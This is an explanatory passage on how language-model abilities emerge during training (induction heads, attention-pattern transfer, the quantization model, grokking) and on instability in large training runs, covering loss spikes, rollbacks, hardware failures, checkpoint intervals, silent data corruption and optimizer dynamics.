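Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They normally require two layers, because a head in the first layer must attach information about the previous token to each position. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested a modified model that mixes each token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion set by training. The mixing replaces the first head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models normally never improve suddenly at using context, but with this change they did, and two-layer models improved earlier than usual. The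 paper also reports switching off individual heads in small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the gain from context.

The evidence for models with up to 13 billion parameters comes from only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, and no heads were switched off. The induction heads and the improvement appeared together, but a third change could have caused both, such as the network first learning to combine its layers. Some induction heads in the largest model also matched words between English, French and German versions of a sentence, so the mechanism isn't limited to literal copying. But induction heads may not remain the main mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, cites later work in which induction heads turned into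 a different kind of head that came to dominate few-shot learning.

Induction heads alone can't explain why a score jumps between two model sizes. The jump that Olsson's team found happens as a model trains. Every standard model with at least two layers formed induction heads, and the gain from context ended up at about 0.4 nats in both tiny models and the 13-billion-parameter one.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained transformers on synthetic data while holding chosen groups of internal signals fixed, and identified three interacting parts that the sudden formation of induction heads depends on. Parts that improve steadily can produce a sudden result if they all have to work at once, which is also why exact-match scores rise late on long answers. Barez and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, many heads developed induction behaviour gradually and their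 combined effect produced the sharp change.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar changes in models trained on ordinary text. They used the ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 154 checkpoints per run. The models had four tasks:

- copying a sequence of numbers
- completing a word that had appeared earlier, such as "attention" after "atten"
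- continuing a numbered list
- identifying an indirect object, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary"

Each task was a prompt with one correct next token. The team counted a skill as present when the model gave that token the highest probability.

On every task, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. In larger models, the jump came earlier on average and occurred in more of their ten runs. Even models about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) often lacked the indirect-object skill.

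For most of a run, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the leap could have taken up to 0.7% of the run. Exact-match scoring can't have caused the leap, because it was measured in probability, which is a continuous metric. But a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on an ordinary probability scale, so the models may have made some progress before the leap. Log-probabilities would be a stricter test because they would show such a rise.

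To find out what had changed, the team transferred attention patterns from the later checkpoint to the earlier one:

1. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but make one head use its later pattern, and measure how much the probability of the right token changes.
3. Repeat this for every head and pick up to 16 that help most.
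4. Run the earlier checkpoint again with the later patterns in all of those heads.

Changing only which positions the chosen heads attend to recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The information at those positions and all later processing still came from the earlier checkpoint, so the earlier network could already do most of what the task required and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. This is the strongest causal evidence so far about how skills appear in models trained on ordinary text. However, the heads were chosen by their effect on the same prompt, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would on a new one.

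A single attention head was seldom enough to produce an ability. Copying numbers, for example, required one head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to copy, as induction does.

Different prompts for the same task produced jumps at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. The 410-million-parameter models often reused heads across copying prompts. The overlap averaged 4.7 times what chance would give and ranged from 1.4 to 7.6 times across seeds.

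### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani's team also built tasks that have one. In one task, the model sees a row of S random bits and must produce a second row of the same length. Each bit of the second row is the parity of the bits at s fixed positions in the first. For example, if those positions are 2, 7 and 11, the output bit is 1 when an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The second row is Ax mod 2, where x is the first row and A is a matrix with s ones in each row.

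Parity gives almost no credit for a partly correct pattern. A head that attends to positions 2 and 7 but misses 11 has learned nothing useful, because the bit at position 11 is random and reverses the answer half the time. Training therefore gives little indication of which way to move until the head has nearly the whole pattern. The number of possible patterns also grows quickly with the length of the row:

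| Bits in the row (S) | Relevant bits (s) | Possible sets of positions | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 3 | 4,960 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 16 | 601 million | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | Learned |

The last row is easy because an untrained head attends about equally to every position, which is already the right pattern when every bit matters. The hardest patterns used about half of the positions.

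In models that learned, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped in steps. In a one-layer model that the team examined closely, one of these drops came when two attention heads switched together from attending to almost every position to attending to those for a single output bit. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

The team then added a bonus to every head's attention scores for the positions of the relevant bits. With 16 bits, 8 of them relevant, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000. Computing the parity was therefore easy once the model's attention was directed to the relevant bits.

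A longer context alone can create the difficulty. In a second task, each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the model had to infer from the context which of 256 rules was in use. The attention pattern was equally simple at every length, but longer rows led to longer flat stretches, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the flat stretch lasted about 100 steps at any length. Changing the number of rules usually didn't affect how long the flat stretch lasted.

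The right positions in these tasks are fixed, but an induction head has to find them from the content of the text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore make an induction head take about four times as long to emerge.

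This may also explain why larger models learn such skills earlier. Adding heads improved learning on both of the artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately. If each head had an independent 2% chance of finding it by a given step, a network with 8 heads would succeed 15% of the time and one with 128 heads 92% of the time. Gradually adding heads would then produce the gradual rise in success rates that Zhao's team found across seeds. But adding parameters in the form of more layers made the parity task harder, and networks with 8 or 12 layers couldn't learn it.

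### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

If individual skills appear this abruptly, the overall loss needs some reason to fall smoothly. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues assumes that models learn discrete skills in order of how often the text requires them. (Numerical quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, is unrelated.)

Let p_k be the share of tokens that require the k-th most common skill, and suppose it is proportional to k^−(a+1). Suppose also that learning any skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, Δ. A model that has learned the first n skills still has to pay Δ on every token that requires a rarer one. Its loss above the minimum, L∞, is therefore

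$$L_n - L_\infty = \Delta\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

With a = 0.4, text requires the 10th skill about 25 times less often than the first, and learning ten times as many skills divides the remaining loss by 2.5. The nth skill removes about a/n of the remaining loss. This is 4% for the 10th skill but only 0.04% for the 1,000th, so the steps soon become too small to see.

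If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size, N, and the loss falls as N^−a, like the size term in the Chinchilla formula. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a rank proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the loss instead falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

Performance on a task should therefore jump if the skills it requires are about equally common, and improve gradually if some are much rarer than others. That would explain why BIG-bench includes tasks of both kinds.

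The artificial task with 500 subtasks supports the derivation. Each subtask was a parity problem on three bits, and networks learned the common ones first. But Michaud's team built the assumed frequencies into the data, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but not whether ordinary text has the same structure.

They also used real text to look for skills inside the smallest model in their Pythia set. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, computed how the loss on each would change with every parameter, and grouped tokens with similar results. Tokens that rely on the same part of the network should fall in the same group. Many of the 400 groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. Baherwani and colleagues later found that Pythia models abruptly learn to continue such sequences, which supports treating this as a discrete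 skill.

The sizes of the groups fell roughly as their rank to the power of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, because the loss of the Pythia models fell as model size to the power of −0.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered this a match. But the theory requires subtracting the minimum loss before fitting the loss exponent, which they did not do. The refitted Chinchilla formula does subtract it and gives a loss exponent of −0.35, which would predict −1.35, though that formula was fitted to models trained on different text. Both predictions are within 0.2 of the measured value, so the test is too imprecise to provide much support for the theory.

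The prediction for data is less accurate. With a = 0.348, the loss should fall as D^−0.26, but the Chinchilla refit gives D^−0.37. At least one of the simplifying assumptions must be wrong for those models, perhaps that every skill takes up equal space or that model size and data limit learning separately. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) drops the second assumption and derives a formula in which model size and unique data together determine how many skills a model learns.

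*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the model for treating skills as independent when some build on others. It also notes that the groups found in trained networks often don't correspond to a skill people can interpret. Michaud's team also raised the question of whether skills depend on each other, and said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

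Even so, the model has been useful for connecting all-or-nothing abilities to average loss. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why an architecture that can solve a few extra artificial tasks might also have a better scaling law on ordinary text. The argument is plausible, but it starts from the assumption that discrete skills exist.

### Grokking and the amount of data

In the parity task, the training loss drops when the model learns, but in grokking the model fits its training data early and starts to generalise only much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this for small networks trained on small artificial datasets, such as tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Accuracy on examples left out of training could stay at chance long after the network had memorised the rest, and then rise to 100%. The network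 needed more training to generalise when the training set was smaller.

Networks make gradual progress during the long wait before test accuracy rises. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of networks that had learned to do modular addition with trigonometric identities. The parts that did this calculation grew steadily while test accuracy stayed flat. Accuracy then rose sharply as those parts became complete and the network lost the parts that had stored memorised answers.

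*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) accounts for the role of data by comparing how large a network's parameters must be to memorise the training examples and to learn a general rule. These networks train with weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Memorising requires larger parameters with each extra example, while the parameters needed for a general rule stay the same size however many examples it covers. Above some critical amount of data, the rule needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so training should eventually favour it.

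The explanation predicts that a network can also lose the ability. The researchers trained networks that had reached 100% test accuracy for another 100,000 steps on only part of their original data. When the remaining set was small enough, test accuracy fell, to about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples. This result is good evidence for the explanation, because without it there would be little reason to expect further training on correct examples to destroy a working rule.

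The critical amount varies, however. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples, at least twice as many, to reach the same 70%. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* concludes that the idea of one critical size is too simple, because a network's starting parameters and course of training also affect which solution it finds.

Grokking probably plays a limited role in the sudden jumps of large language models. Pre-training often uses each text only once or a few times, so the model has little opportunity to memorise the whole corpus first and generalise later. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual training setup. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training.

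### From copying to reasoning

The causal experiments cover simple skills in small models. Olsson's team switched off attention heads only in models with up to six layers, and Baherwani's team moved attention patterns only in models with at most 410 million parameters. In most of this work, researchers found a mechanism in a trained model and then traced it back through earlier checkpoints, so they knew what to look for.

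There is no comparable causal account of broad reasoning. Moving attention patterns between checkpoints explains a single next token, whereas a solution to a maths word problem contains many tokens, each with its own patterns. Models also fail at these problems for more varied reasons. In Wei and colleagues' sample of PaLM's errors, the largest model corrected many misread questions and many missing steps. Its higher score may therefore come from many separate changes inside the network, with no small group of heads responsible for most of the improvement.

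## What goes wrong in large training runs

The studies of attention heads depended on runs that finished and left a full set of checkpoints. Larger runs take weeks or months on thousands of chips, and engineers often have to stop and repair them. Sometimes the training itself goes wrong, with a loss spike (a sudden rise in loss above its recent level) or a divergence (a rise from which the run doesn't recover). At other times the model is fine but a chip or cable fails.

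When a run goes wrong, engineers usually resume from a saved checkpoint. This is called a restart if they use the latest checkpoint, and a rollback if they use an earlier one, which loses more training.

Many spikes do no lasting damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect the model, from wide ones, which last longer and can push benchmark scores close to chance. When Ling's developers detected a spike, they skipped that update and randomly mixed its data into later batches. They still found it difficult to eliminate spikes.

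### PaLM and OPT-175B

Google's PaLM 540B had roughly 20 loss spikes during pre-training. According to *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026), its engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

Meta kept a fuller record of OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3 that it trained in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss diverged several times. The team usually responded by lowering the learning rate and resuming from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but the loss soon stopped improving, so they switched back to AdamW, a variant of Adam.

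When the loss diverged, the signals in the network's last layer also tended to rise sharply, and the loss scale tended to drop to zero. The loss scale is a number by which the program multiplies the loss so that very small gradients don't round to zero in a 16-bit format. The program lowers it when a gradient becomes too large for the format. The team therefore chose restart points at which the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's signals shrank.

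As one precaution before training OPT-175B, the team left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because those parts had caused spikes in the size of the gradient in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training still diverged repeatedly at 175 billion parameters, and the team repeatedly departed from its planned learning rate to recover.

### Counting spikes in K2-Horizon

Counts like PaLM's 20 depend on what someone regards as a spike. The K2 Team used a fixed rule for all six models in *K2-Horizon*, which makes their record the most useful one for comparing runs. At each step t, they computed

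$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here y_t is the loss at that step and m_t is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run. MAD_t is the median distance between the losses in the window and m_t. For normally distributed noise, multiplying this distance by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so z_t is how many standard deviations the loss is above its recent median. A few extreme values hardly move a median, so one spike doesn't make the next harder to detect.

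A spike episode starts when z_t exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. In one example from the 375-billion-parameter flagship, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a z of about 15. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a loss of 0.95 would have been enough to start an episode. Normally distributed noise would exceed a z of 5 about once in 3.5 million steps. Real losses probably have more extreme values than that, so some of the smallest episodes may just be unusual batches.

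The K2 Team counted spikes in both the training that led to the final model and the stretches engineers discarded when they resumed from a checkpoint. Checkpoints were 250 steps apart, so only a return of more than 250 steps counts as a rollback. The flagship trained in two phases, each on different data.

| Run | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) | Rollbacks per trillion tokens |
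|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 | 0.6 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 | 0.05 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 | 2.0 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 | 0.6 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 | 0.2 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 | 4.1 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 | 1.4 |

In phase 1, 69% of the flagship's spikes happened in training that the engineers later discarded, so the final loss curve doesn't show them. The count of 184 discarded spikes includes repeats, because a spike counted again each time it recurred in a replay of the same steps.

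Thirty-five of the flagship's 40 rollbacks followed a spike. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, which is nearly half of GPT-3's training total.

Most of the flagship's spikes were short. Half of those kept from phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. The median peak z was about 17, and the largest was about 950. A much longer spike began at step 84,114 of phase 1. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still above normal when the engineers abandoned that stretch, 433 steps after the rise began. They resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not spike when the run reached the same point again.

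### Repeated spikes near step 199,500

A later problem took dozens of attempts to fix. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 12.4, so the flagship was giving the correct tokens far less probability than that.

The run restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and soon spiked again. Of ten attempts from this checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run then restarted more than forty times from step 200,500, but it got past the last of these spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000.

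There were so many attempts because a program handled most of them. Every 30 minutes, it read the last 35 minutes of losses. If ten consecutive steps all had a loss above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it rolled the run back to the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps. The K2 Team deliberately set no limit on how often the program could return to the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures at one step would alert an engineer, who could then decide how far to roll back.

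If the replay from step 196,000 used the same batches of data, those batches can't have caused the first spike by themselves. The state of the model and optimizer at step 199,500 must also have mattered. Repeating the previous 3,500 steps changed that state enough to avoid the spike, perhaps because tiny rounding differences between replays had time to grow. Restarting from the latest checkpoint can therefore restore the state that leads to the spike.

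*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model with more than a trillion parameters. Simple rollbacks restored the run for a while, but the loss spikes came back. The developers then built an automatic system that rolled the run back a short distance and temporarily changed how the model trained.

### Little warning from the gradient

Predicting spikes would save engineers a lot of training. The gradient norm, a single number that measures the overall size of the gradient, is an obvious candidate for a warning sign, and training programs usually record it at every step.

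The K2 Team tested whether a large gradient norm raised the odds that a spike would start, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds by 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps before had no measurable relation to spikes.

Even the ten-step signal isn't much use as a warning. In the kept part of phase 1, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps, so with odds 1.9 times as high, the chance of a spike beginning at any given step is still less than one in a thousand. The K2 Team also note that the rise may already be part of the spike.

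### Larger models and later steps

The flagship needed the most rollbacks per token, but instability didn't rise steadily with size among the other models. The 7-billion-parameter model had 43 rollbacks, while the 32-billion-parameter model had 13. Both trained on identical batches in the same order, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

The 3.7B and 36B models also trained on the same batches as each other, in a different order from the other pair, and had only one and five rollbacks respectively. The order of the data may have had some effect. But only two models used each order, and the models also differed in design and learning rate. Each model had only one full run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

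A model with more spikes can need fewer rollbacks. The 3.7B model had 226 spikes but only one rollback, so most of its spikes evidently subsided on their own. The 32B model had fewer than half as many spikes but 13 rollbacks.

Except in the 0.9B model, spikes also came later in the K2-Horizon runs than in the K2 Team's previous 70-billion-parameter model. The vast majority of the earlier model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with between 43% and 67% in these runs. An even spread would give 40%. The K2 Team suggest that the learning rate is the reason, because they kept it at its peak throughout these runs but lowered it gradually in the earlier one. The 0.9B model supports this, since it was the only new model with a falling learning rate and had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training. However, it was also the smallest and used much less data, so those differences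 could also explain its early spikes.

Training can also stall when the learning rate is very low. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the 70-billion-parameter model, reports that the training loss stagnated once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the engineers stopped lowering the rate at that point.

The flagship model's mid-training was more stable than its pre-training, with 12 spikes and three rollbacks in 57,000 steps. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the first stage and stayed there.

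### Problems that the loss doesn't show

The 3.7B model's scores on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K fell temporarily during mid-training without a loss spike, so a monitor that tracks only the loss would have missed the drops. The flagship had similar but smaller drops on BBH and on MBPP, a programming test, in its last stage of mid-training. Both scores recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

Many large models, including the K2-Horizon flagship, are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that some experts in one such model effectively stopped working even though the router's statistics still looked healthy. In other cases, the signals inside a few experts grew out of control while the rest stayed normal. The developers had to measure experts individually to find these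 problems early.

Conversely, a visible spike can have little to do with instability. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to unusually repetitive text, such as a passage consisting of a single repeated token. Later, the loss dropped briefly 16 times in each phase of training. The developers had sorted the data in a way that put duplicate passages, which were easy to predict, at the same place in each of its 16 parts. They kept the duplicates because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult.

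### Reports of smooth runs

Some developers have recently reported almost no loss spikes. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) claims that three models, including a large one trained on 17 trillion tokens, had no spikes. The report on Step 3.5 Flash shows one isolated spike in the entire run, on an unsmoothed plot of the loss at every step.

These claims are hard to compare with the 154 spikes left in the K2-Horizon flagship's training run. The K2 Team counted every rise of five standard deviations, which could be as small as 0.06 in the loss and easy to overlook on a chart of a whole run. Checking whether the other models' training was more stable would require applying the same rule to their step-by-step losses, including those from any training that their developers discarded.

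A run without spikes may also have needed repairs. Arcee's engineers worried that long documents were making successive batches too similar, so before the last phase of the large model's pre-training, they changed how their program mixed documents. Step-to-step variation in loss then fell by a factor of 2.4, though the data mix changed at the same time.

Still, the evidence doesn't suggest that frequent spikes are unavoidable at large scale. K2-Horizon's 36B model had only 30 spikes under the strict rule over nearly 22 trillion tokens.

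### Hardware failures grow with the number of chips

Large runs also stop when a single chip stops working, even if the loss is normal. In standard training, each group of chips computes the gradient for its own share of the batch, and the program combines all the gradients before updating any parameters. Large models are also split across many chips, each of which holds only a piece. The other chips can't complete the step without the missing chip's gradient or its piece of the model.

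The training run for OPT-175B used 992 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. Because the machines removed far outnumbered the manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

*opt 175b*, a page of notes on the run and its 114-page logbook, estimates that the job was running for only 52% to 59% of the time between its start and finish. The true share may have been higher, because the estimate assumes that the GPUs always worked at their highest reported speed.

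Meta later trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. A talk on sam.onl (2026) reports that the run had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and that software recovered from 99% of them automatically. That is about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or almost six years of running a single GPU. With 16,000 GPUs, the chance of a full day without a failure would be about 1 in 2,300.

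By the same arithmetic, OPT-175B had about one restart per 14,000 GPU-hours. Llama 3's hardware seems to have been about three and a half times as reliable per GPU, although Meta may have counted failures differently in the two runs. The Llama 3 run still failed more often overall because it used 16 times as many GPUs.

If failures are independent, doubling the number of GPUs halves the average time between them. This rule doesn't hold for shared equipment, because one fault in a network or storage system can stop many machines at once. According to *revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a set of notes on a study by Meta, file systems caused many of the job failures on the company's research clusters. Meta checks the health of each machine there every five minutes.

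New hardware can be less reliable at first. Arcee trained its large model on 2,048 newly released B300 GPUs, which had recurring faults that firmware updates gradually reduced. The engineers kept spare machines ready and set an alarm for when no training step finished within three minutes.

### How often to save a checkpoint

When a machine fails, the run loses the training done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save can delay training. The best interval between saves minimizes the total time lost to failures and saving.

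Suppose that saving takes time S, that failures come every M hours on average, and that the run trains for time T between saves. The share of time spent on saving is about S/T. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it wastes T/2 on average, and the share of time wasted is T/(2M). The total is

$$\text{Lost share} \approx \frac{S}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

This is smallest where a slightly longer interval would save as much in one term as it would cost in the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives −S/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, and therefore

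$$T = \sqrt{2SM}$$

At this interval, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work take equal amounts of time, and together they take up a fraction √(2S/M) of the total. The table assumes that a save stops training for one minute and that failures occur at Llama 3's rate per GPU.

| GPUs | Average time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
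| 1,000 | 50 hours | 77 minutes | 2.6% |
| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |

A run with four times as many GPUs saves twice as often and loses twice the share of its time. Runs lose much less time when saving is faster. If a save took ten seconds instead of a minute, the run with 16,000 GPUs would lose only about 4% of its time.

The formula leaves out the time needed to find the fault and restart. This doesn't change the best interval, but it can take more time than everything in the table. At ten minutes per failure, it would take up another 5% of the time on 16,000 GPUs and about a third on 100,000. This is why developers put so much work into automatic recovery and spare machines.

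It also assumes that the latest checkpoint is good. That holds for an ordinary crash, but after a loss spike, restarting from the latest checkpoint may lead straight back to the spike. The K2-Horizon flagship's deepest rollback went back almost 17 checkpoint intervals, so its engineers also needed older checkpoints. They deleted most of these over time to save space, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps.

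### Chips that return wrong numbers

In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and training continues with it, so engineers don't get the warning that a crash would give them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists hidden manufacturing defects, ageing circuits and overly aggressive voltage or speed settings among the causes. Some faulty chips return wrong numbers consistently, and others only under heavy load.

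The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Many runs, including K2-Horizon's, do most of their arithmetic in bfloat16, which stores a number in 16 bits. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which would probably have no noticeable effect on training, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Error-correcting codes, the usual protection for computer memory, don't catch every such fault. They detect changes to stored bits, so they miss the error if a chip calculates 2 + 2 = 5 and stores the 5 correctly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes such events as relatively infrequent, but warns that even one can disrupt training or lower the quality of the model. Radiation is another possible cause. It is rarely a problem on the ground but could matter more if companies build data centres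 in space.

The largest error isn't always the most harmful. *TrainSDC* (2026) compares the largest change in loss after a fault with the change that remains at the end of training. Some errors faded as training went on, while others biased later updates and did lasting damage. Adam's running averages could be one cause of the lasting damage, because they carry a corrupted gradient into later steps.

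The more thorough ways of looking for faults tend to take more computation. Watching the loss takes little, but reveals only errors large enough to affect the loss. Doing every calculation twice would catch far more, but would take about twice the computation. Engineers can reduce that by checking only selected calculations. To check a matrix product C = AB, for example, a program can add up each row of C and compare the results with A multiplied by the row sums of B. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes less than 0.1% of the work of the multiplication, though it can't distinguish a very small error from ordinary rounding.

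*TrainSDC* proposes a system that checks directly for errors where they are most dangerous and uses lighter monitoring elsewhere. When faults were rare, the system kept results close to those of a run without faults. It also allowed training to converge when faults were frequent enough to make an unprotected run diverge. The researchers introduced these faults on purpose, so the tests don't show how often real chips produce harmful errors.

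*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined real machines with known faults. The researchers ran the same training on a healthy and an unhealthy machine, using software that makes repeated calculations give identical results, so any difference had to come from the hardware. They also replaced the unhealthy machine's intermediate results with correct ones to measure the damage at each stage before errors could build up. The faults occurred at irregular times, and their patterns differed between machines. They corrupted few values but changed some of them by large factors.

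Without such exact repeatability, it is hard to tell whether a faulty chip or an unstable model caused a spike. A spike that disappears on replay, like the one at step 84,114 of the K2-Horizon flagship, could have come from a hardware error that didn't happen the second time, or from a model so close to instability that ordinary rounding differences determined whether it spiked.

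## Why training becomes unstable and what stabilises it

If ordinary rounding differences can determine whether a model's loss spikes, the model must already have been close to instability. Several things can cause this, including update steps that are too long, an optimizer that reacts too slowly and internal scores that keep growing. The effect of long steps is simple enough to work out by hand.

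### A spike with two parameters

The smallest model that spikes has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and training tries to make their product equal 1. Its loss is

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2}{2}$$

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, for example at (1, 1) and (4, 0.25), so the minima lie along the floor of a long valley. The curvature across the valley measures how quickly the slope steepens on either side of the floor. At a minimum it equals w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25).

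In plain gradient descent, each step is the learning rate η times the slope. Near the floor the slope is about λq, where λ is the curvature and q is the distance from the floor, so one step changes the distance from q to (1 − ηλ)q. If ηλ is 0.5, each step halves the distance. If it is 1.5, each step overshoots the floor but ends half as far away on the other side, so the run settles. If it is 2.5, each step overshoots and ends 1.5 times as far away, so the distance keeps growing. The learning rate therefore has to stay below 2/λ. That limit is 1 at (1, 1) but about 0.12 at (4, 0.25).

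Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, follows this model through a spike at a learning rate of 0.95, which is stable only where the curvature is below 2.11. Starting from (1.6, 0.4), close to his starting point, the first steps are:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
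| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 1.67 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps and then falls sharply. The overshooting also moves the parameters along the valley to a flatter part, and the run settles where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit. Farid credits the model to Lewkowycz and colleagues, who in 2020 called this behaviour a catapult. At a high enough learning rate, the run diverges instead of settling.

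Nothing in this example is random and the target never changes, so a spike can occur without a bad batch of data or a faulty chip.

Real networks can train right at this limit. Under plain gradient descent on the whole training set, the largest curvature tends to rise to 2/η and then hover there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Farid trained a one-layer transformer this way with 56 learning rates and three seeds. In the 144 runs that didn't diverge, the largest curvature finished a median of 7% above the limit. In 26 runs that he examined more closely, the average curvature along the direction of the steps was within 0.2% of the limit. High curvature in some direction can therefore cause a spike only if the steps also move in that direction.

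### How Adam can make its own steps too long

Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam changes its effective learning rate during a run. For a parameter θ with gradient g_t at step t, Adam computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

Here m is the running average of the gradients and v is the running average of their squares. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly the averages forget old gradients.

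Adam divides its update by √v, so its effective learning rate is η/√v, which grows when gradients shrink. This rate can therefore exceed the curvature limit even if the curvature never changes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed this on the loss θ²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent is stable on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spiked at learning rates far below that. Momentum, the averaging in m, multiplies the limit of 2 by (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 19 at the usual β₁ of 0.9, so the theory predicts a spike once η/√v reaches 38. The spikes began at almost exactly that value.

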